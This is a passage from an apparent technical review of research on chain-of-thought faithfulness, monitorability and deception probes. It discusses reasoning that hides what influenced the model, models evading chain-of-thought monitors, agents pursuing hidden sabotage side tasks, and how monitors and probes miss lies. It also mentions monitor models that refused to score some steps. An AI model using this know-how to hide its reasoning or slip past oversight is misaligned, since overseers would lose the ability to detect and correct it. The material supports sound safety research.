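An auditor also needs to know which part of the text could have affected the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They used gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They forced an answer after each sentence and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain in confidence:

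$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

Every chain has a largest gain, so this definition alone doesn't show that models commit suddenly. But on one set of maths problems, gpt-oss-20b's largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second-largest, and its confidence was mostly near either its starting level or its final one. Gemma often settled after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The later text often included doubts and rechecking but had little effect on the answer. Scalena and colleagues call it epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the decision without affecting it.

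They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard maths problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they cut the text off at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in only 61%. The comparison isn't quite even, because in the first case the model could still read a complete, correct derivation, while in the second it had no later text in which to recover. The results do show that the model wasn't simply copying whatever numbers came last.

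The boundary is based on forced answers, so it marks only the point at which the text is sufficient for an immediate answer. The outcome may have become likely much earlier, when the model chose its method, as in the hexadecimal problem.

This helps explain how a sharp boundary can coexist with the gradual effect of hints. Macar and colleagues let the model go on reasoning, so they measured how likely it was to reach an answer, not whether it had already settled on one. Many small biases could make an answer more likely before a single sentence settles it. The two studies also used different kinds of question, so this explanation remains untested.

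In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the answer a model has settled on with the answer its written reasoning reveals. At successive points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, they predicted the final answer with a probe on the activations, by making the model answer immediately, and with a text monitor, another language model asked whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, long before the text monitor could identify the answer. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

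The gap between the probe and the text monitor measures how much faster the probe's accuracy improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text monitor improved more slowly than the probe even on hard questions. In smaller versions of R1, answers to MMLU questions could be read less accurately at the start, so a small model may need written reasoning to answer a question that is easy for a large one.

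Backtracking and sudden realisations in the text appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, though the two didn't reliably happen at the same moment. "Wait" may therefore be a good sign that a question was difficult for the model without reliably showing when its internal answer changed.

The probe results also matter for choosing the unit of explanation. A standard linear probe, which reads one token at a time, performed near chance across layers and positions. The successful probe learned which tokens to attend to and pooled their activations. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model updates its belief at particular tokens, so an arbitrary token is unlikely to contain the current answer. Scalena and colleagues likewise gave their probe the ends of several recent sentences. On the maths problems it was trained for, stopping when the probe first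 detected a settled answer kept 89% of full accuracy and saved 39% of the reasoning tokens. Waiting for five such detections in a row kept 98% and saved 26%.

Single-position probes can work when the text has a fixed format. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained a separate probe for every token position and layer. The models computed their answers as they wrote the steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe's accuracy in predicting the final answer was 17.9% before the model started writing and reached 100% during the written steps. Replacing activations in the written steps could change the answer, but replacing those in the question could not.

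### The argument from necessity

These results suggest that written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues this. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), Emmons and colleagues attribute earlier failures to tasks that the model could do without writing. On such tasks, it could reach an answer internally and then write a justification. If a task requires more than the model can do internally, some of the work has to pass through the text, where a monitor can read it.

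A model's later layers can pass results back to earlier ones only through the text, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares to working memory. This suggests that the text will be informative when a task requires that memory. Following a professor's suggested answer requires almost none, since the model only has to copy a letter from the prompt, so hint tests mostly cover cases where the argument doesn't predict informative text. When Emmons and colleagues tested tasks that did require written reasoning, monitors performed almost perfectly.

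Bürger and colleagues object that a task may need written reasoning even though the influence a monitor is looking for does not. For example, a model might need several written steps to convert a patient's laboratory values, then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass. They distinguish four levels of necessity:

- **Level 0.** The model may not need the chain of thought at all.
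- **Level 1.** It needs the chain of thought to reach its answer.
- **Level 2.** It also needs the chain of thought to process the influence in question.
- **Level 3.** It has to devote many consecutive forward passes mainly to that influence.

They tested this on tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 patient attributes. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. To measure an attribute's influence, they removed it from the prompt and sampled many new chains. If $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$ are the rates of correct answers with and without the attribute, then at least this fraction of the correct answers depended on it:

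$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}.$$

For example, if including the patient's age raised the rate from 40% to 50%, age would have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. A reader should then find that age plays a part in the reasoning at least that often. Unlike Young's single pair of runs, this method accounts for answers that would have occurred anyway, but it can't show which answers the attribute influenced.

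In Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required written reasoning, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either. A separate diagnosis task produced similar failures for sex and age. Since the model couldn't have given these answers without writing, the text wasn't merely justifying an answer the model already had.

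The researchers then tested whether the influence bypassed the text. They took chains written without the attribute and found where the forced answer stopped changing. Next, they added the attribute to the prompt, kept the chain's text and internal state fixed, and recomputed only the answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore had to act while the model was writing the chain, which puts these failures at level 2.

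This fits the pattern that Macar and colleagues found with hints. The influence works by changing what the model writes in its reasoning, but the model never mentions the influence there. However, Bürger and colleagues don't know the mechanism, and they tested only harmless influences in models with up to 31 billion parameters.

They still expect the argument to hold at level 3, where the earlier successful experiments probably belong. A sabotage plan with many dependent steps might reach that level, but a motive that slightly tilts each decision might not, however long the task is. Even at level 3, a model could write unrelated words while using the extra forward passes to reason, so the prediction assumes that the model doesn't control its text well enough to hide its reasoning.

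### As models do more without writing

As models improve, they can do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes such gains to better text prediction after pretraining and to some changes in architecture. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

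Astra's looped layers are one possible explanation for the change. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka disagrees, and thinks a more capable model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less (translated by Wallstreetcn as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). But shorter reasoning can't fully explain the change, because Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol even when the two models wrote similar amounts. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

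The argument from necessity still holds, but for fewer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra-class models could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when instructed to. It found no evidence of hidden reasoning inside ordinary text, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This is what the argument predicts, but those tasks are becoming more numerous, and a model may now be able to deceive someone without the written plan it would have needed in 2025.

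### A complete account, or enough to catch a behaviour

Researchers use the term "monitorability" for whether a chain of thought lets a monitor detect a particular behaviour. This is different from whether the chain of thought gives a complete account of the model's reasoning. Monitorability depends on the behaviour, the monitor, and what else the monitor can see.

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how well other models could predict a model's behaviour with and without seeing its explanations. For Qwen 3 32B, the explanations raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, removing about a third of the errors. Bürger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which monitors that read frontier models' reasoning reliably caught the models cheating on coding tasks. To catch a model rewriting a test so that its code passes, a monitor doesn't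 need a complete account of what led to the decision.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* tests this second property directly. It uses 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which cover what influenced a model, what steps it took, and what its output does. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Hint tests cover what influenced a model, so a poor result there doesn't show that a monitor would miss harmful actions. Even when the reasoning is faithful, a monitor can miss such actions if it is weak or is persuaded by the model's justifications. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend comparing monitors that read the reasoning with monitors that see only the actions, to measure how much reading the reasoning helps.

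A low acknowledgement rate is also a bigger problem for explaining a single run than for detecting a habit across many runs. If the written reasoning mentions an influence in 25% of affected runs, a reader of one such run will probably miss it. Over ten affected runs, the chance of at least one mention is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%, if the runs are independent. At 2%, the upper limit Anthropic's study gave after training on exploitable hints, the chance drops to 18%. Independence is also a generous assumption, because some kinds of influence almost never appear in the text, and collecting more runs wouldn't help to detect those.

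## Faulty reasoning steps, checked against the circuits behind them

Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, and an attribution graph explains only one token. Several teams have therefore tried to combine them by tracing the circuit behind each written step. They started with mistakes in arithmetic and logic, because these are much easier to verify than an intention to deceive.

### One graph for each step

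Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether the circuit behind a wrong step has a recognisable shape. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. Train a transcoder for every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and run the model with the transcoders in place of the MLPs. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a token.
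2. Split a solution into steps. At the last token of each step, trace an attribution graph back from the model's predictions for the next token.
3. Prune the graph to the parts responsible for about 80% of the influence on those predictions, then reduce it to a fixed list of measurements. These include the number of active features, the model's uncertainty, the strength and layer of the features, and how densely they are connected.
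4. Train a standard classifier to predict from these measurements whether the step is correct.

The classifier receives neither the text of the step nor the meaning of any feature.

The model solved randomly generated Boolean and arithmetic expressions and school maths word problems from GSM8K. A larger Llama model judged every step. A program also checked the steps for the generated expressions, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps on which the two agreed. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

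They compared CRV with methods that use only the model's output probabilities and with methods that use its activations. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong steps, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Best method using output probabilities | Best method using activations | CRV | CRV trained on one other task (best case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
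| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

CRV did best on all three tasks, but wrong steps are so rare that it would still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of arithmetic mistakes, it has to flag 37% of the correct steps, so only about 3 in 100 flagged steps would be wrong.

The activation-based baselines were also weak. The probes used the average activation over a step, and on two of the three tasks they worked best on the token embeddings, which only identify the words. A probe that learns which tokens to attend to, like the one Boppana and colleagues used, would be a harder test.

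It isn't clear how much the connections in the graph matter. On arithmetic, leaving out the measurements of how the graph is connected lowered the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the measurements of individual features lowered it to 0.88. The feature measurements include influence scores, which depend on the connections, so the graph probably contributes something. But simpler statistics about which features are active might do nearly as well.

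Where the researchers take the graph also limits what it can explain. At the last token of "7 * 14 = 98", the model has already written the wrong number, and the graph explains its prediction of what comes next. The classifier may therefore detect the model's reaction to the mistake rather than the cause, much as the deception features in the rigged-tool case were active only after "491".

Zhao and colleagues also computed the graph one step earlier, before the model had written any of the step being checked. The AUROC fell to 0.86 on arithmetic and 0.69 on Boolean expressions, and stayed at 0.70 on GSM8K. Much of the signal is therefore present before the mistake, although it may only reflect that the next step is hard.

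The last column of the table shows that the signs of an error depend heavily on the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than a simple score based on output probabilities, even though GSM8K is mostly arithmetic in words. A classifier trained on all three tasks scored 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on GSM8K, about as good as classifiers trained on each alone, but only 0.65 on Boolean expressions. An auditor would therefore need labelled examples of the kind of failure they were looking for, and such examples are scarce for deception.

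### Two repaired steps

A circuit can also suggest how to correct a faulty step. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied 7 by 14 without first adding the other 7, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the flag to an unusually active feature in the last layer, which they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero just before the faulty step, the model wrote "Add 7 to the result" and reached the correct answer, 147.

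In the other example, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and got −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gives −41.

These interventions show that the features can affect which operation the model chooses. They don't show why the model skipped the addition, since a feature in the last layer acts directly on the next word and is itself caused by activity in earlier layers. The researchers also knew the right answer and interpreted the features by hand. They present the repairs as a proof of concept, and don't report a success rate over a larger set of mistakes or compare the repairs with suppressing other strongly active features.

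### Comparing circuits with sentences

A step can be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect this by comparing the circuits behind a chain of thought with its sentences. They used the same Llama model and the transcoders that Zhao and colleagues had released.

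To save computation, their method, CIE-Scorer, traces only a few tokens in each sentence. It starts with the tokens at which the model was most uncertain, because a near-certain token is unlikely to involve a decision. Uncertainty can also come from a trivial choice of wording, so the method replaces each candidate token with an alternative and has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. It then scores how necessary the original token was:

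$$N = \lambda D_{\text{sent}} + (1-\lambda) D_{\text{traj}}.$$

$D_{\text{sent}}$ measures how much the meaning of the sentence changed, and $D_{\text{traj}}$ how much the model's predictions for the following text changed. The weight λ is 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the dataset. The final importance of a token is

$$I = \tilde{N}\,(1 + \beta \tilde{H}),$$

where $\tilde{N}$ and $\tilde{H}$ are the necessity and the uncertainty, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β sets how much uncertainty counts. The method traces a circuit from the last of the top-ranked tokens in the sentence and includes only features located at the selected tokens.

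A small neural network then compresses each circuit into a vector. For comparison, Shen and colleagues represent the written sentence by the average of its activations at layer 15. This gives two versions of the chain, one made of circuits and one of sentences, and they draw each as a graph. The connection from sentence i to a later sentence j has the weight

$$A_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[j = i+1] + \eta\,\max(0, \cos(x_i, x_j)),$$

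where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two vectors and η sets how much similarity counts. Finally, the method finds the best match between the two graphs and measures the remaining distance, counting both differences between matched sentences and differences in their connections. A large distance means that the chain is probably unfaithful.

On four sets of questions, covering logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine, CIE-Scorer's accuracy ranged from 69% to 78%. A language model that judged the text alone scored between 53% and 74%. The advantage was smaller by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On the logic questions, for example, CIE-Scorer's F1 was 60.8 and the judge's was 59.4. CIE-Scorer traced 62–69% fewer tokens than CRV and used about half the memory. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four sets.

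Both ways of choosing tokens seem to help. On the logic questions, accuracy fell from 69% to 58% when the method relied on uncertainty alone and to 61% when it relied on necessity alone.

However, training adjusts both sets of vectors so that the distance is small for chains labelled faithful and large for the others. This makes the method an unusual classifier, and the distance doesn't directly measure a mismatch between computation and text. People assigned the labels by looking for signs of unfaithfulness, such as steps that justify an answer the model had already settled on. They couldn't see the model's internal process, so a high score shows that the method agrees with readers of the text. The connections in the "internal" graph also come from similarity between circuits, and don't record whether the computation behind one sentence influenced the next.

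### Why a circuit stops at each written token

Researchers can trace influence within one forward pass using gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number alters another. This method fails when the model picks a token. A slightly stronger activation may raise the probability of "Wait" from 30% to 31%, but a change that small usually doesn't alter which token is chosen. So the gradient through the choice is zero, except at the point where the token flips, where it is undefined. An attribution graph for the final answer therefore treats the tokens the model has already written as fixed inputs.

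One way around this is to trace a separate graph for each token and join them. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) starts from the answer token and traces its circuit to find the earlier tokens that contributed to it. It repeats this for each contributing token that isn't part of the question, then merges the results. In one solution by a small Qwen3 model, the merged graph links the answer, 14, to numbers the model had copied from the question or written in earlier steps.

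Tracing one solution took between half an hour and three hours on one high-end GPU, for models with at most 8 billion parameters. Solutions in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged about 4,200 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues limited each graph to 4,096 features. Tracing every token of a solution that long, with that limit, could produce a joined graph of about 17 million nodes. Nobody could read it without heavy pruning, and pruning may remove the weak influences through which a hint seems to work.

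Dai and colleagues also silenced individual nodes in their merged graphs. Silencing the node for the full stop at layer 25 changed a wrong total of 19 crayons to the correct 17, and silencing the node for the word "the" at layer 20 made the model switch from English to Chinese. Both tokens appear in almost any English text, so these effects are weak evidence of how the model reasons about a particular problem.

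Each circuit explains why the model wrote a token after the text that preceded it, so even a complete joined graph would cover only the text the model wrote. In the hexadecimal problem, such a graph might show what led the model to write "Alternatively" at sentence 13. It wouldn't show that this choice made the right answer more likely, because that depends on the continuations the model could have written.

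Tracing only the answer token can be even less informative. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) includes a graph for a wrong answer to a maths problem. In it, most of the influence comes from the special marker that opens the text, and very little comes from the written reasoning. The paper attributes the error to a built-in bias in the model. But the marker is the same for every problem, so the graph hardly explains why the model preferred this answer.

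### Gradients averaged over many chains

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with sampled choices, and avoids it by asking how the average outcome changes over many runs. Suppose $F(a)$ scores a complete chain of thought $a$, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If z is some adjustable part of the model and $p_z(a)$ is the probability of the chain, the average score is $L(z) = \sum_a p_z(a)F(a)$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, its gradient is

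$$\nabla_z L = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_z}\Big[F(a)\sum_{t}\nabla_z \log p_z(a_t \mid a_{<t})\Big].$$

This is the policy gradient. It uses the gradient of each chosen token's probability, which changes smoothly with z, so it never requires a gradient through the token itself. A researcher can estimate it by sampling many chains. Parts of the model that make the tokens of successful chains more likely get a positive score, even if those tokens come long before the answer. At sentence 13, for example, anything that favoured converting to decimal would get credit for the correct answers that followed.

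One proposal applies this to circuits by giving each connection in the model a dial $z_j$ between 0 and 1. At 1, the connection carries its normal value. At 0, it carries the value it would have for an altered prompt, and in between it carries a mixture:

$$v_j(z) = z_j\,v_j(x) + (1 - z_j)\,v_j(x').$$

Averaging the policy gradient over several settings of the dials would score each connection by its effect on the outcome of whole chains. The main worry is that the estimate would be noisy and might need an impractical number of samples, because a tiny change early in a long chain can send the reasoning in a completely different direction. Switching a component off and resampling many chains could be more reliable.

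No published work seems to have done this for the connections of a circuit, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, have implemented a close relative called Integrated Policy Gradient. It scores components instead of connections, and a component can be either a single number in the residual stream or a sparse feature. The score of component i is

$$\text{IPG}(i) = \sum_t h_{t,i}\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid a_{<t};\, \alpha h_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\,A_t\Big]\,d\alpha.$$

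Here $h_{t,i}$ is the component's activation at token t, π is the probability of the token the model wrote, and α scales the activation from zero to its normal value. $A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the chain turned out than expected. Li and colleagues average the scores over a small set of problems.

They tested the ranking by changing the top-ranked features. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, setting these features to zero cut accuracy on a set of competition problems from 63% to 29%, while setting random features to zero cut it only to 60%. Performance on general instructions hardly changed. Amplifying the top features raised accuracy only to 66%, so the method is better at finding parts the model needs than at improving its reasoning.

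The researchers also compared the ranking with a direct test that switched off groups of neurons and measured the effect. About 30% of the top neurons matched, compared with 6% for a random choice and at most 9% for three older attribution methods. The approximation is clearly better than these alternatives, but most of its top neurons still differ from those found by the direct test.

This method avoids the sampling obstacle by ranking components on their average effect over many problems instead of tracing a circuit. It therefore doesn't show which component influenced which, or what happened in a particular run. Some of the top features have recognisable roles, such as one that is most active in phrases like "Let's start with the first step" and another during arithmetic.

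Li and colleagues note that the outcome score could measure things other than correctness, including safety-relevant behaviour. In principle, an auditor could score each chain by whether it ends in a false report. But like resampling, this would reveal little about a model that lies every time, because no chain would score better or worse than expected.

### A graph from the text alone

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoT2Graph, a method that works from the text of a chain of thought and doesn't use the model's internals. It splits the text into steps at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". A small language model then reads every pair of steps and labels how the later one depends on the earlier one, for example as an inference, a use of background knowledge or a repetition.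 Repeated steps are merged, and a classifier predicts from the resulting structure alone whether the final answer is correct.

On GPQA science questions, the classifier was 65–71% accurate for three reasoning models, 3 to 8 percentage points better than predicting from the length of the chain. In correct chains, it relied most on the first fifth or quarter of the steps, where the model plans its approach. In incorrect chains, it relied more on middle steps that combine many earlier threads. Banfi and colleagues point out that these patterns explain their classifier and not the language model, and that a step that combines many threads may not have caused the error.

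The method takes less compute than tracing circuits, but the amount grows quickly with the length of the chain. The average chain, at 62 steps, has 1,891 pairs of steps to label, which took about 2.3 minutes on a consumer GPU.

The graph method is weakest at detecting mistakes within a step. Using only the graph's structure, it identified about two-thirds of redundant steps, but only 7–8% of steps that contained a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. Banfi and colleagues consider this a natural limit, since a step can depend on the right premises and still contain a calculation error. CRV examines the computation behind each step and does detect such errors, although the two studies used different models and problems.

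AttriCoT, a method from Wei and colleagues, falls between the two. It links steps using the model's own probabilities rather than another model's reading of the text. With it, Wei and colleagues found signs that the first and last steps are especially influential, and that models may refer back to the question in the middle and later stages. But AttriCoT can't show what happened inside a step either.

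The circuit adds little when someone can check a step by reading it. A simple program can verify "7 * 14 = 98" far more reliably than CRV can, and Zhao and colleagues used such a program to label their data. The circuit is more useful for finding something to change, as with the multiplication feature, and in principle for detecting influences that don't appear in the text. Hint experiments would be a good test of whether it can detect them, because researchers know from reruns how often the hint changed the answer. If step-level circuits could distinguish hinted chains from unhinted ones that reach the same wrong answer, they would provide information that a graph built from the text can't.

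## Deceptive answers, detected by pooling over tokens and layers

Tracing a circuit for every written step takes too much computation to use on every deployed agent. A probe takes little enough to run on all of them, and it doesn't depend on the model writing anything incriminating. But a basic probe scores one activation at a time, so using it on a long transcript requires a way to combine thousands of scores into a single verdict, even though a lie may occupy only a few tokens.

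### From one activation to one verdict

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p_{\ell,t} = \sigma\big(w_\ell^\top h_{\ell,t} + b_\ell\big).$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and σ is the squeezing function. Training adjusts the weights $w_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$ so that activations from deceptive examples score high and those from honest examples score low. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far the activation lies along it.

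The simplest ways to pool the scores are to take their mean or their maximum. Suppose 5 tokens in a transcript score 0.9 and the other 995 score 0.05. The mean is 0.054, so an honest transcript whose tokens all scored 0.06 would look more suspicious. The maximum is 0.9, but it depends on a single token. If one honest token in a thousand scored 0.9 by mistake, an honest transcript of this length would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such token.

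Learned attention is a compromise. A second learned vector, q, determines how much each token counts:

$$s = b + \sum_t \alpha_t\,w^\top h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{q^\top h_{t'}}}.$$

If $q^\top h_t$ were 6 higher for the five suspicious tokens than for the rest, those five tokens would get 67% of the weight, and the weighted average of the token scores would be 0.62. But the probe learns which tokens to weight from examples, so it could miss a lie that differs from those in its training data.

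The best pooling rule depends on where the evidence is. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared several rules on Llama-3.1-8B. For detecting high-stakes conversations, where the stakes usually depend on the whole situation, a logistic regression probe that averaged over all tokens did best on new data, with an AUROC of 0.77. Probes on the last token scored 0.69. The replies used to test for sycophancy shared a template and differed mainly in the final answer, so a last-token probe did best, at 0.88, and averaging did worst. Learned attention came close to the best in both cases.

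A researcher must also decide how to combine layers. One option is to train a probe for each layer and average the scores, but this dilutes a signal that is clear at only one layer, just as averaging over tokens dilutes a signal that is clear at only a few tokens. Another is to train one classifier on the activations from several layers together, so that it can learn which combinations matter.

### Different kinds of deception

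A good pooling rule doesn't determine what the probe detects. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B using pairs of examples. In each pair, the model's reply is the same statement of fact, but one system prompt tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be deceptive.

Natarajan and colleagues left out the last five tokens of each reply. In "The blue whale is the largest mammal", this removes the word that makes the statement true or false. The probe therefore can't learn to check facts, and has to separate the pair by the effect of the instruction. They interpret that effect as an intention to deceive. The cut doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that the probe detects a trace of the instruction's wording.

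The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, the layer 2.7% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. Pooling may still matter, since the study varied which part of a fairly short reply to use and didn't compare the mean with the maximum.

Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Across ten test sets, the standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but this choice used the test results. A fairer test used synthetic data for which they knew the kind of deception in advance. There, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

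The largest gain was on a set of lies told under pressure, where the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, and a probe for that kind of lie scored 0.697. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully when asked whether the company had known about a software fault. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the model had abandoned its role.

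The 16 probes probably overlap in what they detect. Six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, gave scores that correlated at about 0.85. Linear probes trained on examples from the test set itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. A linear probe can evidently separate honest from deceptive answers within a set, but it is difficult to find one that also works on the others.

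### One detector trained on many lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to get around this by training each detector on a much broader collection of lies. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. Under their definition, a true statement counts as a lie if the model believes it is false, but a misleading statement doesn't count if the model believes it is true.

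They distinguish contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript, from introspective falsehoods, whose labels depend on what a particular model believes. They trained the probes on contextual falsehoods and false statements about well-known facts, because those labels are easy to check and hold for any competent model. They then tested whether the probes could also detect introspective falsehoods.

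About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". The first answer and the follow-up appear in all four combinations of honest and deceptive. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting that the model lied earlier, since an honest admission of a lie counts as honest. Another 18% contain answers that models wrote themselves, for example in deception games or under instructions to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The data are mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include any written reasoning.

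They trained four kinds of probe, all of which use six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth:

- **LinearEnsemble** has a linear probe for each layer at the last token, and averages their scores.
- **MLPEnsemble** does the same with a small neural network in place of each linear probe.
- **EFC** (early-fusion covariance) joins the six layers at each token and compresses them into a short vector. It then uses the average of these vectors over the tokens and a measure of how their entries vary together. It ignores the order of the tokens.
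- **Axial** is a small transformer that runs on the grid of activations.

The axial probe first compresses each activation to 256 numbers and adds a learned vector that identifies its layer:

$$Z_{t,\ell} = P\,\tilde{h}_{\ell,t} + b_P + e_\ell.$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the rescaled activation, $P$ and $b_P$ compress it, and $e_\ell$ marks the layer. The probe then applies four blocks. In each block, a cell first attends to its own and earlier tokens at the same layer, then to all layers at the same token. Together, these steps let information from an early token at one layer reach a later token at another without comparing every pair of cells. For 30 tokens and six layers, this takes about 6,500 comparisons per block instead of 32,400. The probe produces its score at the last token.

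In practice, the axial and EFC probes cover only the last user message and the last reply. When Hollinsworth and colleagues monitor an agent, they write both of these themselves. After each step, they ask "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answer. They run the probe once with the false answer and once with the truthful one, and take the difference:

$$\text{contrast} = s(\text{“No.”}) - s(\text{“Yes.”}).$$

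So the probes never take the activations at the agent's actions as input. The agent's own attention does much of the pooling, by carrying information from the transcript to the follow-up exchange. As with the monitors that Bowkis and Africa questioned, a suspicion detected at an answer in that exchange may not have been present when the agent acted.

### Agents with a hidden side task

SHADE-Arena gives an agent an ordinary task and, in half of the runs, a hidden side task. A language model labelled the steps, and Hollinsworth and colleagues counted every step from the first sign of the side task onwards as positive. They counted earlier steps as negative, even though the agent already had the secret instruction, so a probe that only detected the instruction would do badly.

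For Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, a set of system-administration and programming tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was much larger at a strict threshold. When each detector could flag only 1% of negative steps in SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe caught 73% of the positive steps, while the agent monitoring its own transcript caught 30%.

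Some of this advantage comes from the design of the test. The monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning. Some of the commercial models also refused to score certain steps, and Hollinsworth and colleagues treated a refusal as the highest level of suspicion, so several of these models could not reach a 1% false-alarm rate. On Kimi K3's runs, where GPT-6.1 Sol had few blocked requests, it caught 65.1% of the positive steps and the best probe caught 64.5%. The probes are still far cheaper to run.

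A false-alarm rate of 1% per step can still flag many honest runs. Honest Qwen runs averaged about 31 steps in SHADE-Arena and 78 in BashArena. If false alarms were independent, 27% and 54% of these runs, respectively, would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster in particular runs, which would lower these figures. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the same runs they used for testing. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real deployments.

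### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

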